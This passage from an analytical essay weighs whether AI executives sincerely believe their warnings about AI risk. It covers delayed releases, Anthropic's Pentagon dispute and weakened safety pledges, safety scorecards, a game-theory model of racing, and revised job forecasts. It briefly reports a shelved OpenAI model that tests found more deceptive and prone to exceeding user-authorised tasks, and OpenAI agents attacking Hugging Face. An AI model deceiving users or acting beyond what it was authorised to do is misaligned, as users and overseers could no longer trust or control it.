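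Executives may also misjudge what will benefit their companies. In 2023, their warnings helped make them sought-after witnesses in Washington, and few people would have predicted talk of a popular movement to ban AI. Alexander's argument is therefore convincing against the claim that the whole industry is following a coordinated plan, but much less convincing against the claim that one company benefits from seeming more responsible than its rivals.

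### What the companies have given up

The money a company gives up is better evidence of its motives than arguments about which strategy would be clever. Amodei has said that delaying models for safety reasons cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay the company would have needed anyway. OpenAI's delays in 2026 and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon are easier to judge, because outsiders can ask what a company that cared only about profit would have done.

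In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically for that reason. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, and it began to do so on 3 September, less than four weeks after the Axios report. It announced the release with "Welcome to the AGI era" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas).

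GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. With suitable tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes strengthened protections against harmful use. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company first gave access to a limited group of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days".

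A company that cared only about profit might also have paused. This company's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and a few weeks of lost sales would cost it far less than being blamed for a wave of break-ins by its customers. The pause also showed those customers how capable the model was.

OpenAI made a larger sacrifice later that month, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI gave up a finished or nearly finished product while competing with Anthropic for customers.

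But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, particularly for businesses that want to give it access to their files and accounts. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a sincere company would shelve such a model 80% of the time and a purely commercial one 50% of the time, a listener who was 50% confident that OpenAI was sincere should become only about 62% confident. Shelving the model would have been stronger evidence of sincerity if customers had been happy with it and no replacement had been close to ready.

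Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain commercially. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. When Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. This threatened its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, and its business with other defence contractors. The conflict continued into September, when the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

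A purely commercial company would probably have looked for wording that let both sides claim success. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the Pentagon and said the deal included similar limits. Anthropic's refusal may have pleased employees and some customers, and it did not prevent a very successful share sale in November. But its executives could not have known in February how the dispute would end, and they risked losing much more than one contract.

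The dispute also concerned how armed forces use AI now. Shoker and other critics say that talk of extinction obscures present dangers of this kind. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will risk money to keep a limit it set for itself. The refusal is only indirect evidence about whether its executives believe their warnings of extinction, because a company could oppose autonomous weapons without fearing that AI will end the human race.

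## The view that the companies' conduct contradicts their warnings

Some critics accept that AI executives are frightened but argue that a company should not race to build a technology it believes could escape human control. Jacob Coxon vouched for the sincerity of AI's builders when he resigned from Anthropic, but he also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety, as Fortune (2026) reported. Outsiders can test this complaint without guessing an executive's motives, by comparing what a company says about danger with its pledges, its lobbying and its training schedule.

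### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Amodei had signed the organisation's extinction warning three years earlier, but the new statement asked people to reject his company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

According to the statement, Anthropic warns that people could lose control of self-improving AI and that such AI could put too much power in too few hands, but it is trying to build it before anyone else does. The statement also says the company uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center also complained that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to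 investors as a core advantage. The organisers concede that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hendrycks said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that convinces itself that its dominance is good for everyone.

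The range of signatories makes it hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's view, but they may agree on less than it seems. The statement accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". An open-source software investor can take this to mean rules too heavy for small developers, while a safety campaigner can take it to mean rules too light for Anthropic. The center's announcement makes the second complaint, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. Some signatories also have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs River AI. Most of the others are academics or campaigners, and few have seen how Anthropic works from the inside.

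The complaint about lobbying grew stronger in October, when Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the competing FRONTIER Act. Hashim thought it arguably made it even harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and feared that passing it would prevent stronger legislation.

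Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that Anthropic's draft bill did not include everything the company wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to write into legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it is asking for. Cimino's explanation may be true, but a company that thinks catastrophe is possible within a year or so has little reason to open with a modest request.

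### Objections to Amodei's plan for pacing

Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, wrote one of the clearest versions of the complaint about conduct in response to Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slowdown. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments seek an understanding with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, but the other two steps depend on other companies and governments.

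Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, though he does not grant Altman or Musk as much. But he argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf thinks all the proposals benefit Anthropic and expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

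Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay calls on governments to make the evaluators compulsory, and Anthropic's June framework would let an agency block a release. Karpf argues more convincingly that even compulsory rules may serve Anthropic if Anthropic designs them. Outsiders can also check his prediction that the company will revise its commitments when they become inconvenient.

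Amodei went further on 30 November, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using any model that "advances the frontier" in research on more capable ones.

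The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a model to estimate how much time these steps would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median estimates, which are highly uncertain.

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
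| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since Amodei is measuring how much ground Anthropic gives up in the race and Lifland is measuring how much safety the public gains. A delay can set a company back enough to suggest that it is sincere while making almost no difference to the danger. However, outsiders cannot be sure that the pause did set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For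 Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for later stages anyway. Another replied that such a public sham would probably prompt an employee to expose it.

Lifland's larger disagreement is about how hard the problem is. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could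 not be built safely.

A company contradicts itself only if its conduct conflicts with its own beliefs. Someone who shared Lifland's view of the danger would be inconsistent if they ran Anthropic as Amodei does. Amodei doesn't share that view, so most of Lifland's criticism, if correct, shows that Amodei is mistaken, not hypocritical. To show hypocrisy, a critic needs evidence that the company broke or abandoned a standard it had set for itself.

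### Promises to pause

Critics who say the companies' conduct contradicts their warnings point mainly to the history of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, was built on conditional promises. If a model became able to help make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

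On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests had not shown clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
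- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had been slow.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Taken literally, the old policy might therefore have required Anthropic to stop indefinitely while its competitors continued. The company said it could have avoided this by defining the future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but that doing so would have defeated the policy's purpose.

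Anthropic also added new duties. It must publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, although it describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Every three to six months it must publish a report on the risks of its models, including any gap between its own precautions and those it recommends for the industry. Outside experts must sometimes review the report. Anthropic amended the policy four more times between April and July, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

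Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. In Khlaaf's view, Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes since its first safety policy, and too little on the harm current chatbots can do. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster race gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments again.

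The November statement said that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its pledges. Anthropic did weaken them by dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, but it announced the February revision in a long post that explained what had gone wrong. The timing of the change is more damaging than the way it was made. A promise to pause becomes hard to keep only when a dangerous model is ready before its safeguards are. Anthropic's reputation benefited from the promise for more than two years, and the company withdrew it before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have been hardest.

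The promise still led Anthropic to build filters that block dangerous questions about biological and chemical weapons, and the company has applied that stricter set of safeguards since May 2025. Anthropic also delayed pretraining nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, when no published promise required it to. A safety framework is therefore an imperfect guide to a company's conduct, because the company can rewrite a strict rule or be more careful than a loose one requires.

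OpenAI gave itself similar flexibility in April 2025. Its revised safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge any adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

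This clause is reasonable for a single decision. If criminals can already download a dangerous model, withholding a similar one protects few people. But the danger can grow if several companies reason this way in turn. Suppose, for illustration, that each company considers an increase in risk of up to 5% too small to matter, and judges its release against the one before. Every company could truthfully say that it added very little, but ten releases that each added 5% would raise the total risk by 63%.

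### How researchers score the companies

Individual episodes can mislead because critics and companies each pick the ones that support their case. Three groups of researchers have tried to score many companies by the same criteria.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, publishes a regular AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories for the July 2026 edition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues,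 2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight promises to the Biden administration, beginning in 2023. The promises included testing models before release and protecting their weights.

| Study | What it scores | Who ran it | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Mostly public disclosures, plus a survey of the companies | A nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk | Anthropic, C+ | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, fail |
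| Stelling and colleagues | Written commitments | SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management | Anthropic, 34% | Median 18%; Cohere lowest at 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Conduct that companies have disclosed | Researchers at Stanford and other universities | OpenAI, 83% | Average 53% |

OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 34% cannot be compared. OpenAI's score measures how well it kept promises the companies had made, while Anthropic's compares written rules with the practices of much older industries.

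None of the three groups could watch the companies at work, so companies got little credit for precautions they kept secret and may have got too much for those they described well. In the White House study, companies averaged 17% for protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of the low scorers may have had good security that they didn't want to reveal to thieves. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they keep their promises in a way others can verify.

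The July index has the same weakness. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and three of them received failing grades. Their safety practices may be worse, but the grades partly reflect a company's willingness to answer questions. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users are supposed to add their own safety controls.

A company's public statements can also count in its favour. *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), which the institute compiled for its previous edition, lists executives' public warnings and records which executives signed the extinction statement. It is a fair measure of candour, but not of whether the companies' conduct matches their warnings, because it counts the warnings themselves.

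The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more useful for its finding about pledges than for its grades. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems became too dangerous, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". The index adds that the same four companies once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans from 2024. Readers can check both findings against the companies' published policies without relying on the reviewers' judgement.

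The institute has a side in this argument. Its chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, signed the November statement against Anthropic, as did David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers. Four months earlier, the reviewers had ranked Anthropic first, with a grade of only C+. The two judgements are compatible, because the best company in a group can still be unsafe. The ranking suggests that hostility to Anthropic did not determine the grades.

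Stelling and colleagues offer the most detailed account of why pledges are so easy to revise. Most companies write that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, which the researchers warn could lower standards across the industry. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores do not simply reflect the limits of what is possible.

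The study scored promises as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic's February revision, and the researchers caution that written commitments may not match practice. California's SB 53 has since given companies a new reason to be vague. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, and the state can prove a violation more easily when the promise is precise.

### Whether stopping alone would help

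The companies' main reply is that if one of them stopped, the others would continue, so stopping would change only who leads. In a July 2026 petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone, and called for an international way to slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

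A small model with invented numbers shows when this reply works. Companies A and B compete for a market worth 100, and each can race or slow down. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both slow down, 30% if one races and 40% if both race. Company A's payoff is its share of the market minus its expected harm from catastrophe, which is the chance of catastrophe times the harm A assigns to one. The last three columns give A's payoff when it puts that harm at 100, 300 or 600. Company B's payoff is calculated the same way.

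| A | B | A's market share | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff if cost is 100 | Payoff if cost is 300 | Payoff if cost is 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 50 | 10% | 40 | 20 | −10 |
| Races | Slows | 90 | 30% | 60 | 0 | −90 |
| Slows | Races | 10 | 30% | −20 | −80 | −170 |
| Races | Races | 50 | 40% | 10 | −70 | −190 |

If A assigns catastrophe a value of −100, it does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 60 instead of 40 if B slows down, and 10 instead of −20 if B races. B reasons the same way, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 10, although each would have got 40 if both had slowed down.

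At a cost of 300, A prefers to slow down if B does (a payoff of 20 instead of 0) but still prefers to race if B races (−70 instead of −80). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company will slow down without being forced to if it has good reason to believe that the other will, which is why proposals for pacing depend on outsiders who can verify what the companies are doing.

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 600, A should slow down even if B races, because −170 is better than −190. In this model, the same holds for any loss above 400, which is four times the value of the entire market. People who seriously fear human extinction would presumably put the loss far higher. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a poor excuse for a company that believes its own warnings, because it describes a company that cares about its market share nearly as much as about catastrophe.

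The companies' better defence is to dispute the 40%. The model assumes that a second racer makes catastrophe more likely. But if A is more careful than B, its presence might add no danger, or might even reduce it by making B less likely to lead. In that case A should stay in the race however terrible a catastrophe would be. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives an example in which things go well about 80% of the time if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of leading, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, and leaving gives 60%.

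But that calculation leaves out how Anthropic affects the speed of the race. If its presence makes every company hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than ten percentage points whoever leads, Anthropic should leave. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, and that this influence is stronger than people think. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". Nobody has measured either effect. The 80% and 60% are guesses too, and a company's founders are badly placed to judge how much safer the world is with them in charge, since the founders of nearly every competitor could believe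 the same about themselves.

The defence is also weaker for a company with a clear lead, which can give up some of that lead for safety and stay ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay is an example. The defence does not justify taking risks that have little to do with speed, such as concealing an accident or publishing a vague safety framework.

The defence also doesn't justify opposing rules that would bind every company. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company gains at most 30 by racing, so a penalty of more than 30 would make slowing down the better choice for both. Each would then get 40 instead of 10. A company that says only competition prevents it from slowing down should want such a penalty. It may still have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, for example because the bill would not bind foreign rivals or would restrict the wrong activities. But OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047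 and to weaken the European Union's AI Act, which is harder to reconcile with its warnings than the speed at which it builds models. Amodei's position in his November essay is consistent with the defence, since he calls for a legal speed limit and for states to remain free to pass stricter laws. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress only weeks earlier fell well short of that position.

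## How messages changed under public criticism

Voters, columnists and politicians criticised OpenAI and Anthropic through most of 2026, and the companies' executives changed some of what they said. Revising a forecast is strategic rather than sincere if the reason is that people dislike it, not that new evidence has come in. Job forecasts are the best place to look for this difference, because Amodei gave numbers and dates that outsiders can compare with employment statistics.

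### The forecast about entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He wanted companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" this. He had already heard the reply "You're just hyping it up", and he had been on stage that same day promoting Claude's ability to write code. But he also suggested a tax that would take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from each use of their models. He said the tax was not in his economic interest, which suggests that his warning was more than a sales pitch.

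According to Axios, Amodei repeated the figure in his January 2026 essay, writing that AI "will disrupt" half of these jobs over one to five years. This was a weaker claim than the one from May, because a job can change a great deal without disappearing, but the word "will" made it more confident. The end of the period also moved from May 2030 to January 2031, because he restated it in January.

Altman's warnings were vaguer. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* reports that in 2023 he said jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". In June 2025 he said on his brother's podcast that many jobs would disappear, but that people had always been good at finding new things to do.

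Both men sounded more hopeful in May 2026. On 5 May Amodei shared a stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, and brought up the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the nineteenth century that people burned more coal once steam engines became more efficient. Similarly, if AI does 90% of a lawyer's work, legal advice may become so cheap that demand grows and lawyers stay busy with the other 10%. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "big disruption". Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that this caveat matters because workers need time to retrain and employers need time to expand.

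Altman went further on 26 May, when he told Matt Comyn, the chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects and was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level jobs. According to *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back* (Rogelberg, 2026), one of Altman's reasons was his own experience of letting AI answer his messages, then going back to answering them himself because people care about dealing with other people. This is weak evidence about a national labour market, and Altman conceded that the danger he had warned about might still arrive.

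Anthropic's retreat, which many news reports described as a joint one with OpenAI, did not last. In the same week as Altman's interview, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labour "at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). In June Amodei wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss, which might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He referred readers to his January essay for why AI's speed might overwhelm the Jevons paradox.

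Amodei questioned the paradox in January, invoked it in May beside a banker whose company is a customer, and questioned it again in June. This looks more like a change of emphasis for an audience than a change of mind. His June essay was less precise, however, giving neither the 50% figure nor a date.

### Autor's two explanations

David Autor, an economist at MIT, suggested two reasons for the softer tone. Executives may have noticed that the labour market was not "imploding" as rapidly as they expected, or realised it was "simply bad business" to say their product would destroy the economy. PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions* cites both remarks from a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report.

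National statistics support the explanation from evidence. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, far below the 10% to 20% that Amodei had said was possible. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment. He found that unemployment had risen no more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why* that McCrory also did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had also found no significant change in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release.

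The evidence on young workers is less reassuring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks monthly employment until September 2025, using records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, after accounting for shocks that affected whole firms. Experienced workers kept their jobs, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it.

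Later studies disagree about whether this has turned into unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a large US government survey to study June to August 2026 and found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployed. But Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. These workers were taking longer to find new jobs, though they were not losing jobs faster.

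The results may be compatible. If a graduate who would once have become a programmer takes a job in a shop, employment in programming falls but unemployment does not rise. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring.

By May 2026 an honest forecaster had reason to doubt that unemployment would reach 20%, but much less reason to stop worrying about entry-level jobs. Amodei's forecast, made in May 2025, was for "one to five years" later. That period began only in May 2026, so a calm first year should have lowered his confidence only a little. It is also not obvious what he could have learned between January, when he repeated the forecast, and May. In February researchers reported that most of 6,000 executives had seen little effect from AI on their operations, and in March unemployment edged down to 4.3%, but both are mild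 evidence against a catastrophe.

Executives in other industries also changed their minds. In surveys by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI to reduce jobs fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 24% that December, Tech Brew reported, and PYMNTS reported 20% for May 2026. Most of these executives do not sell AI, so they had less reason to protect its reputation, though they do have employees to reassure. Most of the fall also came before the spring of 2026, when hostility to AI turned violent and the two companies were preparing to go public. These facts are the best support for the view that executives changed their minds because of what they saw in their own companies.

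The "bad business" explanation has the strongest support at OpenAI. In 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said it was important to "really be straight up" about the groups of workers whom AI might displace. By April 2026 he was complaining about irresponsible talk, and a colleague had promised staff that a positive message would win. OpenAI's executives had therefore adopted a more optimistic tone at least a month before Altman announced that he had been wrong. Altman may have changed his mind sincerely, but his new position was also the one his company already wanted.

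The explanation that companies concluded such talk was bad for business fits Anthropic badly. Amodei raised lasting job loss again in June, the month Anthropic announced its confidential filing for a share sale, when a company with that concern would have had reason to avoid the subject. Huamani's *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (2026) reports that the company also proposed that AI companies, itself included, pay taxes to help workers. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) says the company is "not seeking job displacement" but repeats that some may be unavoidable.

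### Calls for calm in April 2026

Altman's tone on jobs changed after an attack on his house in April. Within days of the attack, someone also fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, leaving a note that read "no data centers". Altman wrote that he was awake in the middle of the night, thinking he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", a line quoted in Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story*. He had also been reading a critical New Yorker investigation of himself. He asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" but said he welcomed good-faith criticism.

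Lehane was more pointed, telling the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that putting such ideas into the world had consequences. He criticised both "doomers" with a dark view of humanity and people who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolours in a beachside home. Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies* that he thought the industry had to do "a much better job" of explaining why AI would be good for families and society.

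Casey Newton answered in Platformer that the executives had raised the alarm themselves. He cited Altman's early warnings, Musk's 2014 remark that "we are summoning the demon", and Altman's 2025 comparison of work on superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. Newton concluded that the public's dislike of AI was "co-created by the people building the systems", not invented by journalists. He also wondered what calmer language could mean. In his view, people should be upset if AI really might be the greatest threat to humanity's existence, as long as they stay peaceful.

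Newton's reply works better against Lehane than against Altman. Altman's post called the public's fear justified and asked people not to throw firebombs, which are consistent positions. Lehane blamed irresponsible talk on "doomers" although Altman, his own chief executive, had signed a statement about extinction. OpenAI also continued to discuss such dangers, and within two months of the calls for calm it was sharpening its warnings about recursive self-improvement.

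### Anthropic's advertisement and the airlines

Anthropic took nearly the opposite course. By August 2026 it had run a television advertisement called "There's hope in hard questions", which opened on a burning house. It then showed a crowd under facial recognition, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Altman wrote that he had taken it for satire. The advertisement is an exception to the cheerful commercials Serazio catalogued, and it shows that at least one company thought it could advertise by showing danger.

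*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) argues that this was a mistake. By the 1930s, American airlines already avoided advertisements that showed mountains, night flying, open water or maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke this taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security while terrorists were threatening transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert says in the article that, as a result, the industry permanently stopped using the word "safe".

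Gioino argues that mentioning a fear strengthens it, even when the speaker means to reassure. Engineers, business customers and investors may take Anthropic's talk of catastrophe as a sign of diligence, but Gioino says a general audience sees the tombstones and concludes that every AI company, including Anthropic, is bringing about a dystopia. Gioino offers no survey of viewers, so this is a plausible guess about what they remembered.

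The comparison also mixes warnings with assurances. Pan Am gave an assurance that events disproved, whereas Anthropic's advertisement mostly warned of danger. An accident would make that warning look prescient, although it would damage the company's claim to be the careful one. Airlines can also leave safety out of their advertising because inspectors and mandatory briefings deal with it. Amodei wants an inspection agency for AI, and he can hardly persuade legislators to create one without mentioning the danger.

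### Amodei's refusal to run a positive campaign

On 15 August Amodei published a post replying to people who blamed him for the public's gloom. He agreed that the public's negative view was a big problem but did not think that warnings from him or other executives were the main cause (quoted in Willison, 2026). He called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades, in which ordinary people suspect that companies, governments and the technology industry are always finding some new way to cheat them. He refused calls for Anthropic to run a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin". He wrote that what would work was "actually curing cancer", and that most people would think an advertisement about doing so was deceptive.

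Amodei also defended his record. According to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, he had written one long essay about AI's benefits and another about its risks, and he complained that people cut his interviews into gloomy clips to attract attention.

In June, Amodei wrote that people worry about AI "because they correctly perceive that its risks are real", and he rejected the idea that the industry needed better marketing. In August he instead blamed an older distrust of institutions. Both explanations may be true, and neither puts much of the blame on his own warnings. If people are responding to real risks, their worry should ease once the risks fall, but if they distrust anyone in power, they will probably discount the companies' warnings along with the promises, and more candour will not help much.

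The most persuasive part of the post is Amodei's admission that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that "we haven’t yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". This is closer to a true statement against interest than most of the warnings are. He then weakened it slightly by hinting at "early glimmers" of remarkable results in biology and medicine.

Amodei also argued that being honest about risks is no worse for public trust than avoiding the subject, and may be better. If he is right, Anthropic loses no public trust by speaking candidly, so listeners should not treat its candour as a sacrifice that shows sincerity. If Gioino and other critics who think the messaging foolish are right, Anthropic loses a good deal of trust, and continuing to speak this way is better evidence that Amodei believes what he says.

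### Complaints from Washington

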